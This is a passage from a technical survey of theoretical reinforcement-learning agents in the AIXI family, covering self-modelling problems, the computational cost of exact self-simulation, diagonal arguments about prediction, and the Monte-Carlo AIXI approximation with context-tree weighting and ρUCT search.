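Wyeth also describes a repair that he and Hutter devised, now called hardened AIXI. In every cycle, the agent recalculates what it would have chosen in each earlier cycle and uses these choices in place of the recorded actions. The history then shows that choosing the right button in the room yielded 10 only one time in five, which the agent can learn like any other fact about its environment. Hardened AIXI thus simulates its past self exactly, by running its own program on its past inputs. However, if a computable approximation has gained computing power since an earlier cycle, the choices it recalculates may be better than the ones it made at the time, and it could mistake its earlier errors for damage.

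### A world model in which the agent's choices do nothing

The robot's world model describes the buttons correctly but not the robot itself. Paul Christiano argues in *AIXI and Existential Despair* that a physical approximation of AIXI could also fail in the opposite way, by finding a world model that explains its own computer so well that its choices no longer seem to matter.

He imagines an agent in an indestructible box, with an input wire and an output wire, in a universe with simple laws. He assumes that once the agent has a description of the universe, it takes another 10,000 bits to define the signals on the two wires. The agent can then explain its percepts in two ways:

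- **Model 1:** The agent's output goes onto the output wire, and physics determines everything else.
- **Model 2:** The agent's output has no effect. Physics determines everything, including what the computer in the box does and therefore the signal on the output wire.

Both models predict every percept correctly. The agent cannot tell them apart by trying unusual actions, because the physics in Model 2 produces those actions too. Their predictions differ only for actions the agent never takes, which Hutter's convergence theorem does not cover. Model 2 is shorter, by around 10,000 bits in Christiano's estimate, because it does not need to specify how the agent's output overrides the physics of the wire, so its weight is about 2^10,000 times as large.

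Model 2 does no harm by itself, because it predicts the same reward for every action and so doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. Models of intermediate length cause the trouble. Christiano describes a Model 3, which is like Model 2 except that the agent receives a large reward if it ever outputs a particular string of 19 bits. If this exception takes 100 bits to describe, Model 3 still has 2^9,900 times the weight of Model 1. The agent outputs the string, receives nothing, and moves on to a model with a different string. Such models determine its behaviour, while Model 1, the only one that describes the real effects of its actions, has almost no influence.

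One commentator objected that each model that adds a reward after some string should be cancelled by an equally long model that subtracts it. Christiano thinks it extremely unlikely that everything cancels. Hutter's assumption that rewards are never negative supports Christiano, because if an agent currently receives 0, a model can add to its reward but can't subtract from it.

Another commentator pointed out that AIXI's mixture does not penalise environment programs for the content of actions, because the programs read actions as input. This favours Model 1 if the actions are hard to derive from physics. For exact AIXI, no program could derive them, so Model 2 would not be in the mixture. Christiano begins by pretending that a physical computer could perform perfect induction, but his argument matters only if it also holds for approximations.

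A computable approximation might avoid this problem. It cannot fully simulate a world that contains it, so it can check Model 2 against only a few of the bits on the output wire, but Model 1 against nearly all of them. If it treated each unchecked bit as a coin flip, Model 2 would lose one bit of its 10,000-bit advantage each time, and the advantage would be gone after 10,000 unchecked bits. The agent would then act sensibly, but only because it had not learned that physics determines its output.

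Christiano does not expect this protection to last. A good method of inference should give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that Model 2 is exactly right, without reducing it for every bit the agent had no time to check. People cannot simulate their own brains either, and many still accept that physics governs them. The agent might also be able to observe its own hardware. The argument therefore works only if the agent uses perfect induction or an approximation that accepts Model 2 without being able to run it. Christiano does not prove that any particular approximation would accept Model 2, so the erratic behaviour he predicts remains a conjecture.

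### Joint AIXI: one distribution for actions and percepts

Models 1 and 2 can differ because AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input and never have to predict them. The most direct fix is an agent that predicts the whole history, including its own actions, from one universal distribution. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent Joint AIXI. They found no solid formal proof that it fails, though others had usually assumed it would.

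Let ξ_U be a weighted sum over programs νᵢ that generate entire histories a₁e₁a₂e₂…, without reading any input. After history H and action a, Joint AIXI predicts the next percept e as

ξ_U(e | H, a) = Σ wᵢ(H, a) · νᵢ(e | H, a), where wᵢ(H, a) = wᵢ · νᵢ(H, a) / ξ_U(H, a)

Here wᵢ is the initial weight of νᵢ, and νᵢ(H, a) is the probability νᵢ gives to the history H and the action a together. A hypothesis now gains weight if it predicts the agent's actions well, so those actions become evidence about the world.

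In the toy problem from the first section, going right always gives a reward of 1 in the generous environment and 0 in the barren one. Suppose one hypothesis combines the generous environment with a 0.9 probability that the agent goes right, and the other combines the barren environment with a 0.1 probability that it does. Both start with weight ½. To evaluate going right, Joint AIXI conditions on having gone right, which raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. It therefore calculates an expected immediate reward of 0.9, whereas AIXI would calculate 0.5. This kind of inference could be useful if the world contained a copy of the agent, because the agent's action would be evidence of what the copy does, but it is misleading if the agent's choice is unconnected to the environment.

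Learning can go wrong even in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same bit as its reward. AIXI learns this easily, since a short program that copies its input predicts every percept. Joint AIXI can't use such a program, because each of its hypotheses must also predict the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability ξ_U gives to the correct copy keeps falling below a fixed level less than 1, however long the agent has watched the environment repeat its actions. If that level were 0.9, the joint probability of the correct percepts would be below 0.00003 after 100 such lapses and would keep shrinking towards zero. Under AIXI's ξ, the joint probability of the same percepts never falls below a fixed positive minimum. Hutter's proof of a bound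 on prediction errors depends on such a minimum, so it does not carry over to Joint AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter also conjecture that ξ_U does better than ξ by an unlimited factor on some histories.

Some of the programs in ξ_U produce the history up to the latest action and then stop, so the lost probability goes to no further percept rather than to the wrong bit. If the sequence of actions is unfortunate enough, this loss does not vanish.

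This suggests normalization as a remedy, which means dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of those probabilities. If ξ_U gives 0.72 to the correct copy and 0.08 to the other bit, 0.2 is missing, and normalization turns these into 0.9 and 0.1. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalized distribution learns every deterministic environment. As long as the interaction never ends, the probability of the correct percept converges to 1 for any sequence of actions, even one chosen by an adversary. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and doesn't cover environments that involve chance, such as those in the toy problem. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to these, but the question is open.

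The negative theorem covers the worst case and does not establish that Joint AIXI would fail in practice. The harmful action sequences must be uncomputable, and Joint AIXI may never choose one. In the copying environment, for example, an agent that settled on always outputting 1 would produce a sequence that ξ_U learns to predict. But Joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it might still choose a harmful sequence even though no program could produce one. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as adversarial because they have no useful guarantee about them, and they leave open whether Joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

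A computable agent in a computable, deterministic environment would produce a computable history, so the harmful sequences could not arise. But the agent could not compute ξ_U. If it used a bounded mixture instead, it would again be missing from its own hypotheses, as AIXItl is from its candidates.

Joint AIXI does not solve the irradiated robot's problem either. It still plans by expectimax and uses its predictions of its own actions only to weight its hypotheses. Even if it had learned to predict that it would press the wrong button, it would value the room at 10 per cycle, as AIXI does. Wyeth therefore prefers an agent that plans only one step ahead and uses the joint distribution to predict its later actions. A reflective oracle would bring the agent's own policy into its hypothesis class.

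## What an exact self-model costs in length, memory and time

An agent that plans one step ahead and predicts the rest can predict most accurately by simulating itself exactly, which takes program length, memory and running time. An exact self-simulation fits easily within AIXItl's length limit but not its time limit. Part of the time problem affects every agent, and the rest arises only because AIXItl tries every program.

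### The text of the program

AIXItl's program is short, as Theorem 14 states, because it stores only a fixed procedure and the numbers l, t and l_P. With l = 20, t = 1,000 and l_P = 100, these numbers take 5, 10 and 7 binary digits, and doubling the time limit t adds one digit.

By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, any program can be rewritten so that it obtains its own complete text while it runs. Simply inserting the text would not work, because the insertion makes the program longer and the copy is then out of date. One method that works divides the program into a short header and a main part. The header runs the main part and passes it the main part's text as data. The main part contains a copy of the header, which is always the same, and puts it in front of the data to get the text of the whole program. The main part occurs only once, so the extra length is a constant, however long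 the rest of the program is. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of its own world, uses this technique, called quining, to let an agent and its universe refer to each other's source code.

Length therefore does not exclude AIXItl from its own list of candidates. Its program is one of the strings of at most l bits once l exceeds the combined length of the fixed procedure and the digits of the three numbers. The program's text determines AIXItl's action after every history, but the agent still has to carry out the calculation to find out what that action is.

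### Room for a running copy

A running program also has a state, which includes everything on its work tapes. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, AIXItl takes about 10⁹ steps per cycle. Each step can fill at most one new cell of tape, so the tapes can grow by up to about 10⁹ cells per cycle. After 100 cycles, they may hold about 10¹¹ cells.

An agent can inspect its state without copying it, but it needs a copy to run itself forward, because running the original would overwrite the state it has to return to. The copy takes as much memory as the original, plus a little for keeping track of the simulation, so an agent whose ordinary work fills more than half its memory has no room for one. If the simulated agent also simulates itself, the copy has to contain another copy. A finite memory can hold such a series only if the copies get smaller and the series eventually ends.

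AIXItl is deterministic, so it could store its program and history in place of the state. With two actions and four percepts, each cycle adds 3 bits to the history, so 100 cycles add only 300 bits. But to recover the state, the agent would have to repeat all 100 cycles, which takes about 10¹¹ steps, and the recovered state could again fill 10¹¹ cells.

*Embedded Agency* applies a similar argument to the agent's whole world. An agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of that world. This limit holds for models that state every detail explicitly. A very regular world could have a short exact description, as AIXItl's state does, but the agent would then need time to compute the details from it.

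The agent could also store its policy as a table, with one action for each situation it may meet. With four percepts and a horizon of five cycles, a table for a fixed policy needs 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 entries. For ten cycles it needs about 350,000, and for twenty about 3.7 × 10¹¹. These counts include only situations the policy itself can lead to. If the table must also cover histories in which something else chose the actions, as AIXItl's candidates must, twenty cycles require about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ entries. Looking up an action is quick, but filling the table requires running the program once for every entry.

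### Why AIXItl cannot be its own candidate

AIXItl needs about 2^l · t steps per cycle and stops every candidate after t steps, so it would stop its own program long before that program had chosen an action. Raising t does not help, because AIXItl's running time rises with it. The following table starts with l = 20 and t = 1,000, then repeatedly raises t to the number of steps the previous agent needed per cycle. This calculation follows from Hutter's bound, though he does not do it himself.

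| Time limit t for candidates | Binary digits of t | Steps AIXItl needs per cycle | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.05 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 1.05 × 10⁹ | 30 | 1.10 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 1.10 × 10¹⁵ | 50 | 1.15 × 10²¹ | 37,000 years |

Each agent in the table allows enough time to run the agent in the row above, but not enough to run itself. From one row to the next, the program grows by 20 bits and its running time grows by a factor of about a million.

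These figures ignore the constant factor in O(2^l · t), which includes the overhead of running one program inside another. They also assume that AIXItl admits all 2²⁰ strings as programs, although 20 bits are far too few for its own code and most strings have no proof of validity. If only 50 programs had such a proof, AIXItl would need up to 50 · t steps, which is still more than the t steps it allows each program.

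AIXItl also has no proof of validity, because it can overrate itself when it switches between programs. The agent in the next row therefore could not admit AIXItl, however much time it had.

In Hutter's framework, the slower agents in the table lose nothing by being slow, because the agent and the environment are each effectively suspended while the other computes. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers point this out in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework* and propose a framework in which both run at once, and an agent that is still calculating keeps giving its last output or a preliminary one. In this framework, if a cycle lasted one second, the agent in the second row would take about 1.1 million cycles to reach its first decision. A self-prediction would also have to be ready before the action it predicts, so an exact simulation would have to run faster than the agent itself.

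### Planners that simulate planners

The table above gives the resources needed to run AIXItl once. A planner has to work out what it would do after many possible sequences of future percepts. The resources this takes depend on whether the planner's horizon has a fixed end.

Suppose an agent with two actions and four percepts plans five cycles ahead by exhaustive expectimax. Its tree has 2⁵ · 4⁵ = 32,768 leaves. If the last cycle is fixed, the agent will look only four cycles ahead in the next cycle, then three, and so on. In the last cycle it has no later self to predict, so the simulation ends there. If each simulated self returns the value of its choice along with the action, simulating it is part of the expectimax calculation, and the total remains 32,768 leaves. If it returns only the action, the planner also has to simulate the selves after it and add up the rewards, which takes 165,888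 leaves, about five times as many.

Working back from the last decision in this way is called backward induction, and it works even if the later selves want something different. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example with three cycles. The agent can take a reward of 4 now, or it can move on for a reward of 1 and let its next self choose between the rewards 3, 0 and the rewards 1, 3. The present self gives the three cycles weights of 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 is worth 8 to it, while moving on is worth 5 if the next self chooses 3, 0 and 9 if it chooses 1, 3. The present self would like to move on and have the next self choose 1, 3. But the next self gives the last two cycles weights of 3 and 1, so it will choose 3, 0. An agent that predicts this takes the 4, because 8 is more than 5.

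With a horizon that moves forward, every simulated self looks five cycles ahead from its own position. For each of the agent's two possible first actions, its second decision can come at any of 4 points, depending on the percept. The third can come at 16, the fourth at 64 and the fifth at 256. That makes 340 points for each first action and 680 in total. (The later actions add no branches, because the simulation determines them.) Running a plain five-cycle search at each point takes 680 · 32,768 leaves, or about 22 million. But those searches assume that the selves after them will choose perfectly by the lights of the present plan, which is the assumption the agent set out to replace. If each simulated planner simulates its own later selves too, the number is multiplied by 680 again. These figures, like the earlier ones, are worked out from the size of the tree:

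| Levels of self-simulation | Leaves | Time at a billion leaves a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain expectimax) | 32,768 | 0.00003 seconds |
| 1 | 2.2 × 10⁷ | 0.02 seconds |
| 2 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 3 hours |
| 4 | 7.0 × 10¹⁵ | 81 days |

A rate of a billion leaves a second is optimistic. With the bounded mixture from the earlier example, the plain search took more than nine hours, and one level of self-simulation would raise this to 270 days.

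An agent could avoid some of this work by storing results and reusing them, which *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI's definition leaves out. Many of the simulated planners examine the same histories, so a program with enough memory could do much better than the figures in the table. The simulation would still never end, because it keeps adding selves that look further ahead. The present planner looks 5 cycles ahead, the last self it simulates looks as far as the 9th cycle, and the last self which that one simulates looks as far as the 13th.

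A planner that ignores how its plans will change can do very badly. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) attribute changes of plan to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions, and they avoid such changes by giving the agent a fixed lifetime. Lattimore and Hutter give an example without a fixed lifetime. An agent with a horizon of two cycles can collect a single reward, worth ½ in the first cycle, ⅔ in the second, ¾ in the third, and so on. In the first cycle, it waits because it can get ⅔ in the next one. It then waits again for ¾, and continues this way forever without collecting the reward.

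Adding levels of self-simulation, which are not part of Lattimore and Hutter's example, does not settle what this agent should do. Call the agent just described level 0. A level-1 agent assumes its next self is at level 0, predicts that it will wait, and so collects ½ at once. A level-2 agent assumes its next self is at level 1, predicts that it will collect, and so waits for the ⅔. But its next self is also at level 2 and waits too. Agents at odd levels collect in the first cycle, and agents at even levels never collect.

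Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's selves in different cycles as players in a game. They prove that such a game always has an equilibrium, in which no self can gain by being the only one to depart from the common policy, provided that very distant rewards hardly matter. The example has two equilibria. The agent is ready to collect either in every odd cycle, which earns it ½, or in every even cycle, which earns it ⅔. An equilibrium is a fixed point, a prediction that remains true when every self acts on it. An agent that could find one directly would not need to simulate itself level by level, but it would still have to choose between the two. Lattimore and Hutter consider this a reason to use discounting that avoids changes of plan.

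Removing the end of the agent's life can be as harmful as moving it. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that has worked for s days in a row can take s² days of holiday, and only the holidays bring rewards. If the agent lives for 110 days, it works for 10 and takes the other 100 off. With an infinite horizon, it can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so it never stops working.

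Geometric discounting is less risky. It counts a reward n cycles away γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. According to Lattimore and Hutter, this is the only form of discounting based purely on delay that never makes an agent change its plan. They also show that ignoring rewards beyond a large enough depth does little harm. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, all rewards 66 or more cycles away add up to less than 0.01, so the agent can treat the cycle before them as the last one throughout the calculation. The regress then ends, but an exhaustive search of those 66 cycles would have about 4 × 10⁵⁹ leaves in the present example.

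Even without exhaustive search, an agent cannot keep simulating its next cycle in full forever. Let Tₖ be the number of steps it takes in cycle k. If its calculation in every cycle includes a complete step-by-step run of its calculation in the next one, then Tₖ > Tₖ₊₁ > Tₖ₊₂, and so on. Step counts are whole numbers that cannot be negative, so they cannot decrease forever. The agent therefore needs either a last cycle or a point at which it stops simulating and uses a method that takes fewer steps.

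### Programs that do the opposite

Some programs are easy to predict without running them step by step, but no method can do this for every program. Suppose a method correctly predicted the action of every agent. We could then write a contrarian agent that obtains its own text by Kleene's theorem, applies the method to it and does the opposite of what the method predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is uncomputable uses the same diagonal argument, with an environment in the role of the contrarian.

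Lloyd's *A Turing test for free will* (2013) applies such arguments to a decision-maker who tries to predict her own decisions. His first argument follows Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, and shows that no general method can determine whether a decision-maker will ever reach a decision, or which one. This matters little for AIXItl, which always acts within a known number of steps, so anyone with enough time can predict it by running its program.

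Lloyd's second version adds a deadline. Every decider answers yes or no to each question within T steps, and silence counts as no. (T may depend on the lengths of the decider's description and the question.) We can number the deciders and write their answers in a table:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
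| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

A contrarian reverses the answers on the diagonal, so it answers no, yes, no. It differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and so on. Suppose some method could predict every entry in the table within T steps. The contrarian could use this method, reverse the result and also finish within T steps. It would then be one of the deciders, say number 7, and on question 7 it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. So no method can predict every decider within T steps.

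This sketch ignores the time it takes to reverse an answer. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns counted the steps more carefully in 1965, when they proved what is now called the time hierarchy theorem. It says that with sufficiently more time, machines can solve problems that no machine can solve in the original time. Lloyd reports their result that computing the contrarian's answers takes at most O(T²) steps. Later constructions need only about T · log T steps on machines with several tapes. The general theorem therefore shows that predicting a decision sometimes takes longer than making it, but not that it must take much longer.

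Lloyd concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." This is true of step-by-step simulation, but for prediction in general he proves only that any method that works for every decider must take longer than T for some decisions. Elsewhere he writes that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort on average as making it, but the diagonal argument does not establish this. For example, a program might search all 32,768 leaves of a tree, discard the result and always go left. Anyone who noticed this in its code could predict its decision in far fewer steps than the program takes to run.

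It is not known whether most programs allow such shortcuts. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, discuss the physicist Stephen Wolfram's suggestion that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome without going through nearly all the details. They conjecture something stronger, that for most programs, any universal machine that reproduces the output must use some form of step-by-step simulation, even if it has unlimited time. Textbook universal machines work this way. But Krumm and Müller could not settle the conjecture, and much of their work is a search for a precise version of it. An agent designer therefore cannot rely on it to rule out self-prediction that takes little computation.

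Even a correct self-prediction can prevent an agent from evaluating the actions it won't take. An agent that is certain it will go left cannot calculate the probability of a reward given that it goes right, because the calculation divides by the probability of going right, which is zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability, even though the agent's policy is deterministic.

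### Strong predictors have to be long

The diagonal argument also has a consequence for length. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, takes any program p that predicts the next bit of a sequence and constructs a sequence that p always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what p predicts after seeing the bits before it. The program that generates this sequence contains p and a few extra instructions, so it is only a constant number of bits longer than p.

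Suppose p can learn every sequence that has a program of at most n bits, meaning that it eventually stops making mistakes on each one. The sequence that defeats p is not one of these, so its program must be longer than n bits. Since that program is only slightly longer than p, p itself must have nearly n bits or more. A predictor that can learn all sequences with programs of up to a million bits must therefore be at least about a million bits long, even with unlimited time and data. Legg argues that the same holds for agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict the results of their actions.

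Despite this, AIXItl's program can be short, containing only the digits of l rather than l bits of information, because AIXItl has a time limit. Legg describes a predictor that learns all sequences with programs of up to n bits by running these programs in parallel. Some of them never produce their next bit, so the predictor uses a stored count of the programs that go on producing bits forever to determine when to stop waiting. That count takes up about n bits. AIXItl doesn't need it because it stops waiting after t steps, but it therefore can't use any program that needs longer.

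The extra length is necessary only for sequences that are very slow to compute. Legg shows that one predictor of fixed length can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all n from some point on. If an agent and its deterministic world are both computable and reasonably fast, this predictor can eventually learn the agent's sequence of actions, so a self-model need not be long. However, the predictor is extremely slow, because after n bits it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. For n = 20 this comes to about 4.4 × 10¹² steps, or 73 minutes at a billion steps a second. For n = 30 it takes 146 years at the same speed.

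Legg also shows that in any consistent formal system there is some n beyond which nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits, although such predictors exist. If there were such a proof, a short program could search for it and output the predictor. The search program and the digits of n would then be a short description of the predictor, but the earlier result says that its shortest description must have about n bits. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. The result concerns success on a whole class of sequences, so it does not rule out proofs about what one particular program will do next.

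### The price of trying everything

None of these theorems contains the factor 2^l. The first agent in the table of time limits takes about 10⁹ steps to choose an action, and a simulator with an overhead of log T would need about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps, or half a minute, to predict that action. The second agent needs 13 days because it also runs about a million other programs, each for as long as the first agent takes. The factor comes from comparing all candidates, which an agent would have to do even if it never predicted itself. Hutter's method for avoiding the factor changes how the agent searches and does not affect the diagonal argument.

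The factor of 680 in the planning example also depends on the agent's design, because the agent simulates a complete planner at every point it might reach. An agent that examined only a few likely futures would run fewer simulations, and one whose later choices followed a simple rule could predict each choice in a few steps. AIXItl's tapes grow by up to 10⁹ cells per cycle because it runs many programs, which is also the source of the factor 2^l. An agent with a single program would have only one set of tapes to copy.

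However well it is designed, an agent that simulates itself exactly needs memory for the copy as well as the original, and the simulation takes at least as many steps as the real run unless the agent finds a shortcut. If each copy simulates another, the agent also needs a way to end the series. The diagonal argument rules out a shortcut that works for all programs, but an agent only has to predict its own program, and its designer can choose one that is easy to predict.

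Lloyd describes a case in which prediction took little computation. He and his wife used to have lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and feel that he might order anything, but he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife could predict this without simulating his deliberations, because she had seen what he ordered on earlier visits.

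## Sampled search with a simple stand-in for the future self

A planner that lacks the compute to simulate its later selves can replace them with something much simpler, such as a random choice of action. The first practical approximation of AIXI, described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), did this. It replaced the universal mixture with a fast predictor called context-tree weighting, and the full planning tree with a search that samples possible futures. The agent, now usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, learned several small games on an ordinary workstation.

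### Context-tree weighting

The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each percept one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees. In each tree, the most recent bits determine a path to a leaf, which gives the probability that the next bit is 1. That probability is (*b* + ½) / (*a* + *b* + 1), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of zeros and ones that came next when earlier bits led to the same leaf.

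Context-tree weighting (CTW) averages the predictions of all suffix trees up to a maximum depth D, giving more weight to trees with shorter descriptions. With D = 1 there are two trees. One ignores the previous bit, and the other keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. Both start with weight ½. Suppose the agent sees 1, 0, 1, 0 after an initial 0. The first tree assigned this sequence probability 3/128 and the second assigned it 18/128, so the second now has 6/7 of the weight. The second tree predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability 5/6 and the first with probability ½, so the weighted average is 11/14, or about 0.79.

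The number of trees grows roughly as 2 to the power 2^D, and the agent used depths of up to 96. CTW can still compute the average exactly because the trees share their parts. Each node combines two possibilities, that the tree ends there or that it splits:

P(node) = ½ · P(bits seen here, from the counts) + ½ · P(left child) · P(right child)

A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so an update takes about D steps. The tradeoff is a much smaller class of environments than AIXI's. Veness and colleagues do not expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

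The trees use the bits of the agent's own actions as context, but CTW, like ξ, never predicts those bits, so this half of the agent contains no self-model.

### ρUCT: growing only part of the tree

In one test domain, the agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with four actions and two possible percepts, and looks 12 cycles ahead. The full planning tree has 8¹², or about 69 billion, paths. The agent made near-optimal decisions with 500 sampled paths, which took 0.3 seconds.

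The search algorithm is called ρUCT. It starts with a tree that contains only the present history and repeats these steps until time runs out:

1. From the present history, it moves down through the part of the tree it has already built. It chooses the actions by a rule explained below and draws the percepts from CTW.
2. When it reaches a history it has not visited before, it adds that history to the tree.
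3. From there to the horizon, a fixed "rollout policy" chooses the actions. In nearly all the experiments this policy picked every action at random.
4. It adds up the rewards along the path and updates the average reward stored at every point the path went through.

The agent then takes the first action with the highest average. CTW also learns from the imagined percepts during each simulation, then reverses these changes afterwards, so the search can account for what the agent would find out.

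The rule in step 1 has to divide simulations between actions that look good and actions it has hardly tried. It tries every action once and then picks the one with the highest score:

score(a) = V̂(a) / (m · (β − α)) + C · √(ln T / T(a))

V̂(a) is the average reward after action a, m is the number of cycles left until the horizon, and rewards lie between α and β. T is the number of visits to this point, and T(a) is the number of those visits in which the search tried a. The second term for an action grows when the search tries other actions instead.

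Suppose the agent already knows the rules of a four-move game in which each move is A or B. It receives a reward only at the end, which is 1 if every move was A, 0.3 if the first move was B, and 0 otherwise. Of the first 100 simulations, 80 began with B and averaged 0.3. The other 20 began with A and averaged 0.1, because two of them happened to earn 1. With C = 1, the scores are 0.505 for A and 0.315 for B, so the search tries A again. With C = 0.1, they are 0.073 and 0.099, so it stays with B. Raising C therefore makes the search tree broader and shallower.

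### The choices the search assumes

MC-AIXI-CTW models its later choices in different ways at different depths of its search. Inside the search tree, the score rule stands in for those choices, and from the edge of the tree to the horizon, the rollout policy does. The agent doesn't represent itself past the horizon, because rewards there don't count.

In the next cycle, the agent will search again, with new simulations and a horizon one cycle further on, and take the action with the highest average rather than follow either rule. The simulated later self performs worse than the real one because it keeps trying inferior actions to gain information within the tree and chooses without searching outside it.

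During training, Veness and colleagues made the agent take random actions with a probability that declined slowly. In their rock-paper-scissors task, this probability was still about 90% after 10,000 cycles, so for that period random rollouts described the agent's future behaviour better than the tree did. They turned this exploration off before measuring performance.

### How random rollouts reject a good move

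In the four-move game, A is the right first move for a player who will keep playing A. A random successor does so with probability ½ · ½ · ½, so rollouts estimate the value of A at 0.125 and B at 0.3. A planner that compares first moves only by random rollouts will therefore choose B. More simulations reinforce this mistake, because they bring the estimate for A closer to 0.125, which is its correct value for a player who continues at random.

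ρUCT can correct the error because its tree grows. If the search has learned to choose the second move well and leaves only the last two to chance, A is worth 0.25. If it also chooses the third move well, A is worth 0.5 and overtakes B. The stored averages lag behind these values, since they still include the early simulations and the exploratory ones. As the number of simulations tends to infinity, the tree fills up to the horizon, the rollouts drop out and the estimates converge to the expectimax values.

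That guarantee gives no useful estimate of how many rollouts a long game needs. If A must be followed by 20 more correct moves, about one random rollout in a million reaches the reward, and a batch of 25,000 has roughly a 2% chance of finding it. Until then, every path after A has returned no reward, so the search can't use the averages to choose which one to extend.

Veness and colleagues tested the difference directly. They replaced ρUCT with a planner that tries each first action and continues at random, using the same learned model, horizon and number of simulations. The table shows the average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles, with budgets that they found sufficient for near-optimal play by ρUCT:

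| Domain | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Search time | ρUCT | First action, then random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
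| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The large gap in Extended Tiger fits the task's rules. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time, but it works only while the agent is sitting, and the agent must stand up before it can open a door. Finding the gold gives a reward of 30, and finding the tiger gives −100. After hearing the tiger once, an agent that stands up and opens the door it believes safe can expect 0.85 · 30 − 0.15 · 100 = 10.5. A random successor is equally likely to open either door, for an average of −35 however well the agent has listened, so standing up looks much worse than listening. The score of −0.97 is close to what an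 agent would earn by listening forever. In the ordinary Tiger task the agent never sits, so the search can evaluate opening the correct door as a first action, and random rollouts do little harm.

In most of the other domains, the two planners perform nearly equally well. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest test problems, in which an accurate model of the environment matters more than planning several steps ahead. The table is therefore weak evidence that random stand-ins are harmless in general.

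They also tried a much larger task, a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. With 500 simulations and a horizon of four cycles, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and more simulations improved its play. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight, perhaps because nothing within its four-cycle horizon distinguished one direction from another.

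### Learning the stand-in from past actions

The rollout policy can also be learned. In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues used CTW to predict the actions that ρUCT chose, then sampled the rollout actions from these predictions. This clearly improved performance in the cheese maze, where a mouse looks for cheese and can't always tell which cell it is in from what it sees. They report similar behaviour in the other domains they tested.

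The rollouts then contain a learned model of the agent's own policy. This takes little computation, because the agent uses its earlier searches to predict the outcome of later ones instead of running them. Self-AIXI, an agent that plans one step ahead, relies entirely on such predictions.

In the four-move game, a learned policy that continues with A 80% of the time raises the value of A to 0.8³, or 0.51, which is enough to beat B without a search tree. A and B break even when the policy continues with A about 67% of the time. But an agent that has always opened with B has no record of how it plays after A. Its learned stand-in may be no better there than a random one, in which case the agent will keep opening with B. Forcing it to try A as a first move would not be enough, because it would also have to play the later moves well often enough to learn that it plays them well.

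### Sampling in place of AIXItl's proofs

Di Franco's *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) starts from AIXItl and proposes replacing its search for proofs of valid approximation with statistical estimates. The programs are recurrent neural networks, which feed part of their state back into the next step and can in principle imitate any Turing machine. They produce an output at every step, so the agent never has to wait for a program that may not halt. The network's speed relative to the environment replaces the time limit t, and its available memory replaces the length limit l.

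The algorithm draws a sample of networks, favouring those that need few bits to describe. After every percept, it reweights them by how well they predicted it. If a few networks have nearly all the weight, it draws a new sample around the successful ones. It checks for this using the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For example, four networks with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an effective sample size of about 1.06. Di Franco suggests resampling when this figure falls below, say, half the number of networks in the sample.

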